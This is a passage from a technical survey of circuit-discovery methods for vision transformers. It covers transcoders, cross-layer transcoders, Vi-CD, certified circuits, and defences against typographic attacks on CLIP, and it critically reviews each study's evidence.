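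The circuits also leave out the operations that connect one layer's features to the next. As *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) notes, attention is the only part of a ViT that moves information between patches. If an apple spans many patches, a detector for its whole outline can't activate until attention has combined information from them. The gradient behind an edge includes the effect of attention, but the edge doesn't show which head moved the information, which patches it came from, or whether the MLP contributed most of the effect instead. Other researchers study these operations directly, either by training sparse replacements for the layers, as in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), or by building circuits out of attention heads and MLPs, as in *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026).

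This omission can matter a lot when a model handles position inside attention. DINOv3 and some other recent models do this by rotating the vectors that attention uses to compare patches. They apply the rotations at every layer, by angles that depend on each patch's row and column, instead of adding a position vector to each patch. Mannes and colleagues found no position features in these models as selective as those in older ones, but they also found SAEs less reliable on these models. When they switched off the rotations in only the first six layers, the later layers rebuilt 50% to 71% of the lost spatial structure, measured by how similar the activations of nearby patches are. In such a model, a circuit made only of residual-stream features would probably contain features that depend on position, but no position detectors to explain them.

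Even when a circuit works well, people need labels for its features to understand it. A circuit with three nodes in each of eleven layers needs up to 33 labels for one image, and one with 30 nodes per layer needs up to 330. Most of those labels won't exist yet. In layer 8 of the supervised ViT, Kim and colleagues labelled 200 features, less than 7% of the more than 3,000 in the dictionary. They labelled by hand because automatic methods depend on a fixed vocabulary and tend to miss subtle features, which are common in the middle layers. They hope their 6,600 labels will help others develop and test better automatic methods, though they accept that the labels are partly subjective.

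## Replacing the layers of a vision transformer with transcoders

The residual replacement model does not explain the layers, because each SAE describes the activations at only one point. Its edges can show that the "green" feature contributed to the "green fruit" feature in one image, but in another image "green" might have no effect on "green fruit", or a different feature might activate "green fruit".

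A transcoder models one part of a layer, the MLP. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it receives the MLP's input *x* and learns to predict the MLP's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

Here TC(x) is the transcoder's output. The second term is the usual sparsity penalty, which TopK versions leave out. After training, researchers can run the model with the transcoder in place of the MLP.

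Each transcoder feature has an input direction, from the encoder, that determines what activates it, and an output direction, from the decoder, that it adds to the residual stream. For example, a feature could respond to round green shapes and add a direction for apples. An SAE feature can't do this, because an SAE is trained to reconstruct its own input.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed transcoders on language models. In a blind rating, they found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. Modelling a layer's computation did not seem to make the features harder to interpret.

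### How one feature contributes to another

Take a source feature *s* and a target feature *t* in a later layer. Before its ReLU, the target's activation is

uₜ = eₜ · x + cₜ

where eₜ is its input direction, cₜ is an offset and *x* is the residual stream at that point, leaving normalisation aside for now. The source added its activation aₛ times its output direction dₛ to that stream, so its contribution to the target is

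attribution = aₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

If dₛ is (0.6, 0.8) and eₜ is (0.5, 0.25), their dot product is 0.5. A source activation of 4 then adds 2 to the target, and an activation of 1 adds 0.5. The activation depends on the image, but researchers can compute the dot product from the weights alone, much as the Distill team read connections between InceptionV1's neurons.

Normalisation and attention complicate this, because their effects vary with the image. Researchers therefore freeze both at their values for the image they are studying, which makes the path between two features linear. The formula becomes

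attribution = aₛ × dₛᵀJeₜ

where the matrix J describes how a vector added at the source's position arrives at the target's position. But J changes from image to image, so the fixed match applies only to direct connections within one position. This is a serious limit for CLIP, because the final answer comes from the class token and a patch can influence that token only through attention.

Freezing attention also hides why the model attended to a patch. For example, a patch might hold information that would add 10 to a target feature at full attention. If a "wheel" feature raises the attention weight from 0.1 to 0.5, the patch adds 5 instead of 1. "Wheel" is responsible for the extra 4, but the graph omits this contribution because the weight is frozen at 0.5. A feature that another feature has switched off doesn't appear in the graph either, because its activation is zero.

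### Cross-layer transcoders in CLIP

A feature in an ordinary transcoder writes only to the output of its own layer's MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, it also writes to the outputs of all later MLPs, with a separate direction for each. The prediction for layer *j* is

ŷⱼ = f₁W₁ⱼ + f₂W₂ⱼ + … + fⱼWⱼⱼ

where fᵢ lists the feature activations in layer *i*, and Wᵢⱼ holds the directions in which those features write to layer *j*.

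In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues applied this design to two CLIP models, ViT-B/32, which cuts an image into 49 patches, and ViT-B/16, which cuts it into 196. They trained separate transcoders for each model on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes), COCO (everyday scenes) and ImageNet-100 (a subset of ImageNet). Each layer has 12,288 features, and the main version keeps 128 active at each position. Twelve layers need 78 sets of output directions, so one transcoder has roughly 850 million weights, about ten times as many as the image model itself.

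This version left 9% to 10% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained in ViT-B/32, and about 6% in ViT-B/16. Those figures come from feeding each layer the original model's activations. When transcoders replace several MLPs at once, errors in early layers alter the input to later ones. To measure the effect, Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLPs and tested how well CLIP still classified images.

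| MLPs replaced in ViT-B/32 | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 43.1% | 80.4% |
| All 12 layers, class token only | 61.7% | 43.4% | 80.9% |
| Last five layers, all positions | 62.1% | 43.1% | 80.4% |
| All 12 layers, all positions | 51.1% | 39.1% | 68.9% |
| All 12 layers, all positions, ordinary transcoders | 53.9% | 39.5% | 70.1% |

Replacing MLPs with transcoders works well in late layers but poorly for patches in early ones. ViT-B/16 was more robust to the replacement. When a transcoder variant that learns an activation threshold for each feature replaced every MLP at every position, the model's score fell by 3.5 points on CIFAR-100, 0.6 on COCO and 1.2 on ImageNet-100.

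The class-token result is less impressive than it looks. The original MLPs still process every patch, and the class token still reads from those patches through attention. Gandelsman and colleagues had also replaced the MLPs' direct contributions in a larger CLIP model with their averages and lost little accuracy. Chatzoudis and colleagues didn't test a crude replacement, such as each MLP's average output at the class token, so it is unclear how accurate a replacement has to be to pass this test.

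Predictions can also change while accuracy stays the same. On CIFAR-100, replacing the MLPs with transcoders at the class token in all 12 layers changed 10.4% of ViT-B/32's predictions but not its accuracy. Replacing them at the patches in the last five layers changed 15%. About as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. To explain why CLIP gave a particular answer, the share of unchanged predictions matters more than accuracy.

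### Which layers contribute to the last one

The cross-layer version was slightly less accurate than ordinary transcoders when it replaced everything. Its advantage is that it divides each MLP's output among the layers whose features produced it. Chatzoudis and colleagues score source layer *i* by

score = (cᵢ · ŷ) / ‖ŷ‖²

where cᵢ is that layer's contribution and ŷ is the sum of all the contributions. If three layers contribute (3, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 0), the sum is (4, 0) and the scores are 0.75, 0.5 and −0.25. Scores always add up to 1, and a negative score means that a layer partly cancels the others.

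At the patches, each layer accounts for most of its own MLP's output. At the class token, layers throughout the network contribute, and several early ones score at least as high as the last. The order varies between images, so the study doesn't produce a fixed list of the most important layers. The scores concern only the last MLP's output, which is one of many contributions to the vector that CLIP compares with captions.

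To test the scores, Chatzoudis and colleagues removed source layers from the reconstruction of that last output. On ImageNet-100, removing the highest-scoring layer lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the four highest-scoring of the 12 layers left it at 80.6%. The results were weaker on the other datasets. On CIFAR-100, removing the top layer lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 59.7%, but keeping only the top four lowered it almost as much, to 60.0%. On COCO, neither change had much effect. Removing a random layer would have been a useful comparison.

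A deeper problem is that giving early layers direct credit for a late MLP's output can hide intermediate steps. CLIP's last MLP receives only the residual stream that reaches it. If feature A activates B in the next layer and B activates C in the one after, ordinary transcoders need three active features to represent the chain. A cross-layer transcoder can predict the same outputs with only A active, because A can write to all three layers' outputs, but this omits the steps through B and C.

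*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* showed this in a toy model whose true circuits were known, and found that common sparsity penalties can encourage it. Some of the contribution attributed to early layers at CLIP's class token may therefore come from the transcoder's design. Comparing the paths with those from ordinary transcoders would help check this, but Chatzoudis and colleagues compared only the accuracy of the two kinds of transcoder.

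They also attributed outputs to whole layers rather than to named features. To illustrate a layer's contribution, they looked up training images with similar feature activations. For a photograph of surfing, the matches from early layers had similar colours and layouts, and those from the last layers were other surfing photographs. This gives a rough idea of what each layer represents but does not identify a circuit.

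### From fire to anger

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) traced individual features to learn how a model recognises an abstract concept such as "angry", which has no appearance of its own. Metonymy means using one thing to stand for something related. For example, an icon might show anger as a face surrounded by fire. They hypothesise that the model recognises the fire and uses it as evidence for anger.

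They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts and traced circuits for 3,000 of the icons. A third of these contained no written label, a third consisted mainly of the written word, and a third combined the word with a picture. The models were DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP. Each layer had an ordinary transcoder with 49,152 features, trained on ImageNet. Replacing all 12 of OpenCLIP's MLPs with transcoders lowered its accuracy on the icons only from 74.3% to 72.9%, a good result given how different the icons are from the training photographs.

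To build a circuit, Ding and colleagues computed attributions between features, kept the positive ones and passed credit backwards from the score for the correct concept. They divided each feature's credit among its sources in proportion to their positive contributions. For example, if a feature has a credit of 1 and its sources contribute 3, 1 and −2, the sources receive 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The circuit therefore omits features that matter only because they suppress others.

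Most of the credit in OpenCLIP went to layers 0 to 1 and 4 to 5. Features for colours and shapes received the largest share at every depth, but the shares for objects, abstract ideas and text gradually increased with depth. When an icon was mainly a written word, many paths ran from features for colours and strokes to features for fonts and letters. This text pathway was much weaker in DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions.

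The feature names are less reliable. Ding and colleagues had GPT-5-nano, a language model from OpenAI, list the things visible in each icon, and matched each feature to the words whose presence correlated with its activation. For each icon, they removed any word that did not apply to it, so a feature that responds to both red things and circles is called "red" when the icon has no circle. This makes circuits easier to read, but it also guarantees that the labels fit the icon, even when the feature is polysemantic.

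The same step weakens one of their checks, in which annotators judged whether a labelled concept helped to convey the icon's meaning. Annotators found a specific relation for 74.6% of the links from the circuits, compared with 22.9% when the researchers swapped in the wrong abstract concept. However, fire helps to convey anger in that icon whether or not the network uses it. Labels from randomly chosen active features on the same icon would have been a better control.

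Ding and colleagues tested the circuit more directly by adding random noise to the features on the paths with the most credit. At the highest noise level, disturbing features that held 10% of the credit raised the model's loss by 1.45, cutting the probability of the correct concept to about a quarter of its original value. Disturbing features that held 90% of the credit raised the loss by 3.40 and cut the probability to about a thirtieth. Disturbing the same number of features outside the circuit raised the loss by less than 0.006.

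That comparison is probably too easy, since about 95% of features are inactive on a typical icon and a random sample would contain mostly inactive ones. A comparison with equally active features from outside the circuit would show more clearly whether the tracing had found the right ones. The experiment also shows only that the circuit as a whole matters. To test the metonymy hypothesis, one would suppress the "fire" feature and check whether "angry" becomes less likely while the likelihood of concepts that don't depend on fire stays the same.

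### A description with 1,024 active features

Each of these transcoders keeps 1,024 features active at every position, or 2% of its dictionary. The MLP's output has only 768 coordinates, so any 768 independent directions are enough to write it exactly, and a limit of 1,024 does little to keep the description short. The MLP's own hidden layer has 3,072 neurons, only three times the number of active features.

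The full description is too long for anyone to read. With 50 positions and 12 layers, OpenCLIP produces 614,400 feature activations for one icon. Many of these are the same feature active at different positions, but if 5% of the 589,824 features are active somewhere in an icon, that is still about 29,500 different features.

Averaging over positions and tracing backwards reduces this to a circuit of 16 to 643 features, with an average of 162. A person could read through 162 features with patience, although each label may be up to ten words long. Ding and colleagues mostly summarised the circuits instead, sorting the features into four types and grouping similar paths.

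Their recovery experiment shows how much this smaller description leaves out. When they kept the circuit and disrupted everything else, the score for the correct concept fell to about that of a random circuit of the same size. They then restored other features, starting with the most active. Restoring 3% brought back about half of the original score, and restoring 4% brought back 98%.

They describe this 4% as a small complement. If it means 4% of the whole dictionary, it is about 23,600 features, which is most of the number active on a typical icon. Even if it means 4% of only the active features, it is nearly 1,200, about seven times as many as the circuit contains. The circuit seems necessary, because restoring everything outside it did not recover the prediction, but this human-readable part is far from enough to produce the prediction.

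### Tracing Mars in Gemma 3 4B

Researchers have also used transcoders in models that generate images, as in *DifFRACT* (2026), and in vision–language models, which answer questions about images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studies one of the latter, Google's Gemma 3 4B. Its vision encoder turns an image into 256 vectors, which a 34-layer language model processes together with the prompt. The transcoders replace the language model's MLPs, so the circuits begin after the vision encoder. Each transcoder has 163,840 features, 48 of which are active at a time.

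In one example, the input was a picture of Mars with the prompt "This is the planet". A general planet feature activated more specific ones, and then a feature that responded to both the word "Mars" and pictures of the planet. Planet features also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contained neither.

As a test, Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and switched on features they had found in the circuit for a picture of Earth. Later features and the model's answer changed to Earth. This form of activation patching shows that the Earth features can control the answer, but strong Earth features might produce "Earth" even with the Mars features intact. Changing the two groups separately would show the effect of each. Yang and colleagues judged such interventions by inspecting examples and gave no success rate.

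Computing one graph for a simple question took 20 minutes on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, and collecting example activations for about 1,000 features took 20 hours of processor time. Experts then grouped features with similar roles by hand to produce the final circuit. Grouping can make a complicated graph readable, but another expert might group the features differently, and the study doesn't measure how often experts would agree.

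### Error, size and human work

| | Chatzoudis and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance | 9–10% (ViT-B/32), about 6% (ViT-B/16) | 7.8% (OpenCLIP), 2.0% (DINOv2) | Plotted by layer, no average given |
| Active features per layer and position | 128 | 1,024 | 48 |
| Coordinates in the MLP's output | 768 | 768 | 2,560 |
| Human work | None on individual features | Checks of automatic labels | Experts interpret and group features |

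The first column understates the size of the cross-layer description, because the last MLP's output can use 128 features from each of 12 layers. That total of 1,536 is more than Ding and colleagues use for the same layer.

The errors are hard to compare directly because the models and test images differ, but using more active features probably helps explain why Ding and colleagues could replace every MLP with so little loss of accuracy. Gemma's transcoders show that a much smaller number is possible, at least in a language model. In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) later trained transcoders with 64 active features on the same model. These left 4.9% of the variance unexplained, almost the same as the 4.8% for SAEs. In their examples, a word's probability fell more when they removed the image patches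 that transcoders rated most relevant to it than when they removed those chosen by SAEs.

Some of this training may also be unnecessary. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared transcoder features with the hidden neurons of language models, including Gemma 3 4B. Many features had nearly the same input and output directions as a single neuron, and in late layers these often accounted for more than half of all feature activations. The other features were less likely to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder with a different random seed.

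Keeping only the most active neurons and adding a small learned correction also preserved Gemma's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Transcoders were still better at isolating some narrow concepts, such as particular pairs of words, which single neurons almost never isolated. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied a language model, and none of the three image studies compared its features with the hidden neurons of the MLPs that the transcoders replaced. For CLIP, that comparison would need only the existing transcoders and the model's weights.

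## Finding circuits among attention heads and layers

SAEs and transcoders add thousands of features that researchers have to train, check and name before they can interpret a circuit. Another approach uses the attention heads and MLPs a transformer already has. The common twelve-layer ViT has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, connected through the residual stream, and researchers search for the connections that a particular behaviour depends on. This avoids reconstruction error because nothing replaces the model's own parts, but the units are coarse, and a single MLP may contribute to many behaviours.

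### Earlier automated searches

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated this search for language models with an algorithm called ACDC. Working backwards from the output, ACDC tests one connection at a time. It replaces the connection's value with the value from a corrupted prompt, which doesn't call for the behaviour, and drops the connection if the model's predictions barely change. In one test, GPT-2 Small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. But the results depended heavily on the settings and the corrupted prompts, and the search tended to miss heads that make the correct answer less likely. Later methods save time with the gradient shortcut, either in its basic form (edge attribution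 patching, or EAP) or averaged over several steps (EAP-IG).

*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) searches vision models for neurons instead of connections. Its method scores pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers by activation times gradient, then repeatedly reselects a fixed number of neurons per layer until the selection stops changing. From 100 photographs of cars, it recovered the car circuit that the Distill team had found by hand in InceptionV1, along with more neurons that respond to cars. The researchers also trained InceptionV1 on pictures that each combine two objects, such as a sports car and a loafer. When they cut the sports-car circuit, the model divided its predictions roughly evenly among the classes that include a loafer, which suggests that the circuit carried little information about anything except sports cars. The main limitation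 is the fixed number of neurons per layer, since some layers may need more than others.

### Painting out the object

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, published in April 2026, Nina Żukowska and colleagues adapted ACDC to vision transformers. They call their method Vi-CD, for Visual Circuit Discovery.

A researcher can corrupt a sentence by changing a word, but an object in a photograph usually covers many patches, so Vi-CD uses ForAug, a dataset of ImageNet photographs in which software has replaced the main object with plausible background. A photograph of a zebra is then paired with one of the same scene without the zebra. Żukowska and colleagues used 128 photographs per class, all of which the model classified correctly.

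During the search, each head or MLP *v* receives

input to v = Σ [iᵤᵥ rᵤ(x) + (1 − iᵤᵥ) rᵤ(x̃)]

where the sum runs over every earlier component *u*. The term rᵤ(x) is that component's output on the original photograph, and rᵤ(x̃) is its output on the painted-out copy. The switch iᵤᵥ is 1 if the connection is in the circuit and 0 if the search has dropped it. (For the search to work, rᵤ(x) has to be the output after any earlier changes. Otherwise, dropping a connection early in the network could never affect the final score.)

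Suppose three components send 2, 1 and 0.5 on the original and 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 on the copy. With all three connected, the receiver gets 3.5. Dropping the first connection, which replaces its 2 with 0.2, reduces the total to 1.7. Dropping only the second reduces it to 3.4, and dropping only the third changes nothing. If dropping a connection changes the score for the correct class by less than a threshold, Vi-CD leaves that connection out and moves on to the next.

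Vi-CD speeds up the search by giving all the heads in a layer one shared input, while keeping each head's output separate. In a model with twelve layers of twelve heads, this reduces the possible connections from 11,611 to 2,041. However, a circuit can then show which head sent information but not which head in a later layer used it.

### Circuits for ImageNet classes

Żukowska and colleagues tested Vi-CD on a ViT-B trained on labelled images and on OpenCLIP. To score a circuit, they kept its connections intact, replaced the values on all other connections with those from the painted-out copy, and measured how often the model still predicted the correct class. On the ViT-B, accuracy was nearly perfect with about 200 connections, less than 10% of the total. EAP-IG, the best of the gradient methods, needed about ten times as many for similar accuracy. On OpenCLIP, Vi-CD also found small, accurate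 circuits, while the gradient methods' circuits had low accuracy until they included a much larger share of the connections.

The tenfold difference may reflect noisy gradients as much as differences between the circuits. Kim and colleagues found that correcting noisy gradients greatly improved their feature circuits in the same kinds of model, and *Seeing Through Circuits* describes no such correction for EAP or EAP-IG. A corrected version would make the comparison fairer and would still need much less compute than Vi-CD, which has to test every connection by patching.

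Related classes had more similar circuits, as measured by Jaccard similarity (the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either). In OpenCLIP, the circuit for Pembroke corgis overlapped more with the one for Cardigan corgis than with those for revolvers or fish. The revolver circuit was most similar to those for rifles and assault rifles. This is consistent with the model reusing connections for similar objects, although a shared connection may carry different information for each class.

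### Why repeated runs disagree

When Żukowska and colleagues ran the search 20 times for each class, with a new sample of 128 images each time, the circuits had Jaccard similarities of about 0.6 to 0.8. At that level, two circuits of 200 connections each would share about 150 to 178 connections. Two random sets of that size would share only about 20, so the overlap is clearly not due to chance. About a third of the connections (34.5%, presumably of those that appeared at least once) were present in at least 90% of runs.

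Connections from attention heads were the least stable, and most appeared in fewer than half the runs. This makes it harder to determine how information moves between patches.

The researchers think the model has several partly overlapping circuits that can perform the same task. They suggest treating the results as a distribution of plausible circuits instead of looking for a single correct one.

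Redundancy would produce this pattern. Suppose two heads both detect stripes and either is enough to recognise a zebra. Dropping the first barely changes the score, because the second still works. The second is now essential, so the search keeps it. A slightly different sample of images or a different search order could reverse the choice. But the intact model uses both heads, so either circuit alone would be an incomplete account of how it recognises zebras.

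The method may also be underdetermined, meaning that many circuits satisfy its criteria and the criteria do not determine which one the model uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated this in networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to check every candidate circuit. Many different circuits reproduced the networks' outputs perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

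In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how a much larger network, GPT-2, chooses which of two names completes a sentence. They searched for a second circuit by penalising overlap with the first. The two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both performed the task perfectly but shared only 96 connections, a Jaccard similarity of 4.1%. They conclude that several mechanisms coexist in the model during normal operation.

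The reported figures give some reason to doubt that the model uses several independent mechanisms. Removing the first circuit cut accuracy to 46.2%, about chance level, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remained. An independent second mechanism should have kept the model working. The 96 missing connections may have been essential, or other parts of the model may have interfered. The search also favoured circuits whose removal damages performance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that several circuits can meet the criteria than that the model uses several mechanisms.

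Neither explanation accounts for the effect of sample size. In Vi-CD, the overlap between runs rose steadily as the number of images increased from 8 to 128. The model's redundancy doesn't depend on the number of images used, so some of the disagreement must come from small samples. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) likewise argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a circuit can vary because the data are limited, or because even unlimited data would not single out one answer.

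In language models, Méloux and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.56 between circuits from resampled data. They tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and Vi-CD's circuits reach that level at best. A connection's importance varied considerably between inputs even when they measured effects exactly instead of estimating them from gradients. Photographs of a class may vary even more than the formulaic sentences used in those tests. Stability also depends on the search method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a revised gradient method found circuits at least as stable as EAP-IG's, and often more stable, with similar faithfulness.

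Larger samples would help separate these explanations. If the overlap levelled off well below 1 as the samples grew, sampling noise could not explain the remaining differences between circuits. Researchers could then check whether circuits from different runs perform the same function, for example by comparing their outputs on new images. The Vi-CD study reports no such test, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) includes a functional test of this kind and found that its circuits were not interchangeable.

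### Keeping only the stable parts

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the unstable parts of circuits with a method that can be added to an existing circuit search. For each ImageNet class, they started with 50 images, deleted each with a probability of 60%, and ran the search on the remaining images, about 20 on average. They repeated this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit only if the results show, with high statistical confidence, that the search selects it more than 95% of the time. Components that the search rejects more than 95% of the time are left out, as are those in between.

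This gives a mathematical guarantee against small changes to the set of images. Replacing one image affects only the runs that include it, which is 40% of them. A component with 95% of the votes would therefore keep at least 55%, still a majority. Replacing two images could affect 64% of runs, enough to overturn the result. In general, the number of changes the guarantee covers is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

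where τ is the required share of votes, *p* is the probability of deleting an image, and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ at 0.95 and *p* at 0.6, *r* is 1. The guarantee for most of the vision results thus covers adding, removing or replacing one image. Raising *p* to 0.99 extends it to 59 changes, but then a set of 50 images shrinks to an average of half an image per run. Anani and colleagues needed about 1,000 images per class for that setting to work well.

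The paper also states that a certified component's place in the circuit cannot change within this limit, but the proof shows only that the component keeps a majority of votes. After one replacement, a component could fall from 96% to 56% of the votes, which is still a majority but below the 95% threshold, so a new certified circuit would leave it out.

The circuits in this study consist of channels, not connections. The main experiments used a ResNet-101 with 3,840 candidate channels. Anani and colleagues set every channel outside a class's circuit to zero, then measured accuracy on images of that class. For each method, they reported the circuit size with the highest accuracy.

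| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes) | 81% | 93% | 98% |

On ImageNet, certified circuits used 34% of the channels, compared with 70% for ordinary circuits. In the circuit for digital watches, many of the channels that certification removed responded to hands and wrists, which often appear with watches but aren't part of them. A majority vote over the same 1,000 runs performed worse, so the strict threshold seems to help. On a ViT-B/16, however, certification changed the best accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points.

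Certified circuits from repeated runs had an average similarity of 0.973, but this isn't comparable with Vi-CD's 0.6 to 0.8, because the certified runs all started with the same 50 images and differed only in the random deletions, while each Vi-CD run used a new sample. Certifying Vi-CD's circuits would also take a lot of computation, because each decision depends on the connections Vi-CD has already dropped, so scores can't be reused across runs. Anani and colleagues were able to reuse each image's scores across all 1,000 of their runs, which kept the total computation to about 2.4 times that of a single search.

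### Accuracy on a single class

Vi-CD and *Certified Circuits* both evaluate a class's circuit mainly by its accuracy on images of that class. This measure doesn't count false positives, so a circuit that classified every image as a zebra would get a perfect score for the zebra class.

The results on ImageNet-A suggest this is a real problem. The full model recognises 7% of these photographs, while the certified circuits recognise 94%. A circuit meant to explain the model should reproduce its mistakes as well as its successes. Removing channels that support other classes probably makes the target class a more likely prediction, whether or not the circuit has isolated how the model recognises that class.

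The ImageNet-O result is even harder to interpret. The images show objects outside the 1,000 classes, so it is unclear how a circuit could name the correct class. A score of 98% there looks more like a false-alarm rate. Testing each circuit on images of other classes would show how often it wrongly names its own class, but Anani and colleagues don't report this.

Żukowska and colleagues ran a test that addresses part of the problem. They combined the circuits for two classes and used them to classify images of both. Circuits that favoured their own class regardless of the image would do badly on this test. The combined circuits could tell the classes apart without further training, which is better evidence than accuracy on one class. However, the pairs came from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, such as churches, parachutes and a kind of fish. Similar classes, such as two breeds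 of corgi, would have been a harder test. The researchers also tested circuits by intervention, using them to counter misleading text in images.

The choice of replacement values affects the results, as in any patching experiment. Anani and colleagues set the rest of the vision model to zero, while Vi-CD fills it with activations from the painted-out picture. For language models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zeros and values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

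The connections that Vi-CD drops still carry information about the scene. Suppose a model recognises koalas partly by the eucalyptus around them. The eucalyptus appears in both the original image and the copy with the koala painted out, so Vi-CD can drop connections that carry only that signal without affecting the score. The signal still reaches the output through connections outside the circuit. Random circuits of the same size performed poorly, so the background is not enough by itself. But the finding that 10% of the connections are sufficient applies only when the other 90% supply a realistic background.

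Żukowska and colleagues wanted this effect because they were looking for circuits that recognise objects. It also prevents Vi-CD from finding background shortcuts like those Kim and colleagues identified in their feature circuits. One could look for such shortcuts by keeping the object and painting out its surroundings.

Even an accurate circuit of this kind shows only where information flows. A connection from a head in layer 4 to the MLP in layer 7 might carry information about stripes, legs or something nobody has named, and the circuit doesn't show which patches the head attended to. Kim and colleagues' circuits, by contrast, include named features but leave out the heads and MLPs that connect them. Żukowska and colleagues suggest looking for the interpretable neurons behind each connection. Researchers could also label a connection by measuring which SAE features change when they cut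 it, then test that label on new images.

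## Stopping written words in an image from misleading CLIP

CLIP can label a cat as a goose if someone writes "Goose" across the photograph. Gabriel Goh and other members of the Circuits group described this failure, now called a typographic attack, in 2021. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), they showed that sticking a handwritten label on an object makes CLIP classify the object as whatever is written on the label. In SCAM, a later benchmark, written words lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

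Researchers have built defences against this failure from three kinds of internal explanation: SAE features, attention heads, and the connections between components. This makes the failure a good practical test of those explanations. If an explanation correctly identifies the parts that read text, removing them should make CLIP worse at reading and stop written words from determining its answer, without harming its recognition of objects.

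### Suppressing features that respond to text

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, first measured how many features can control CLIP's output at all. They trained SAEs with 49,152 features on the residual stream at each layer of a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32. To test a feature, they set it to 150 at every patch, a strength beyond which nothing more changed, and compared CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words before and after. The feature's steerability is

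S = average over images of Σ (new probability − old probability)²

where the sum runs over the words. If the feature moves nearly all the probability to one word, S is close to 1. If it divides the probability evenly among four words, S is about 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Joseph and colleagues counted a feature as steerable if S was above 0.10, which corresponds to about ten words.

In layer 11, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features (11%) passed, and about 100 of those moved all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon". In the deeper layers, typically 10% to 15% of features passed, about the same share as for single coordinates of the residual stream. The SAE's advantage is its size, since it has 64 times as many features as the stream has coordinates. In a sample of a quarter of each, features gave access to about 550 of the words and coordinates to about 50, though each coordinate gave access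 to more words on average.

A steerable feature also may not have a clear meaning. A feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally gets the same score as one that promotes two words for helicopters. And because the test uses such an extreme strength, it is weak evidence of what the feature does in an ordinary photograph.

Joseph and colleagues therefore also suppressed features at their normal strengths, in tasks where a misleading cue causes errors. They selected features that were more active on average when the cue was present, set them to zero in one layer at a time, and chose the cut-off using validation images. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to classify gender and the cue was blond hair. Suppressing blondness features in layer 7 or 8 raised accuracy on the worst group from 77.8% to 81.1%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose most when they suppressed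 features in layer 2, from 22.4% to 24.6%.

These gains are small. The CelebA percentages are all multiples of 1/180, which suggests that the worst group has 180 photographs and that the best result is six more correct answers. Joseph and colleagues also picked the best SAE for each layer from several. When they allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4%, the best results were much higher, at 86.7% for CelebA (layer 9) and 36.6% for Waterbirds (layer 5). Suppressing random features changed almost nothing, so the choice of features matters. The best layer depends on the cue, and Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse cues such as backgrounds are easier to separate in early layers.

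For written words, they tried only the last layer. They compared ImageNet photographs with and without an added word, selected the features whose average activation rose by at least 1 when the word was present, and added others with similar directions. This gave 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary. The table shows accuracy with these features set to zero on three sets of pictures, mostly of objects with misleading notes stuck to them. Defense-Prefix, the main competing method, leaves the image model unchanged and inserts a learned token before each class name in the caption.

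| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE features | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points. Used alone, the defence beats Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, where its one-point lead is about one photograph out of 110, although the paper describes it as state of the art. Joseph and colleagues also did not report a control with random features for this task, as they had for the other two. Still, the two defences together did best on Disentangling, which makes sense because one changes the image vector and the other changes the text vector.

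### Switching off the heads that look at text

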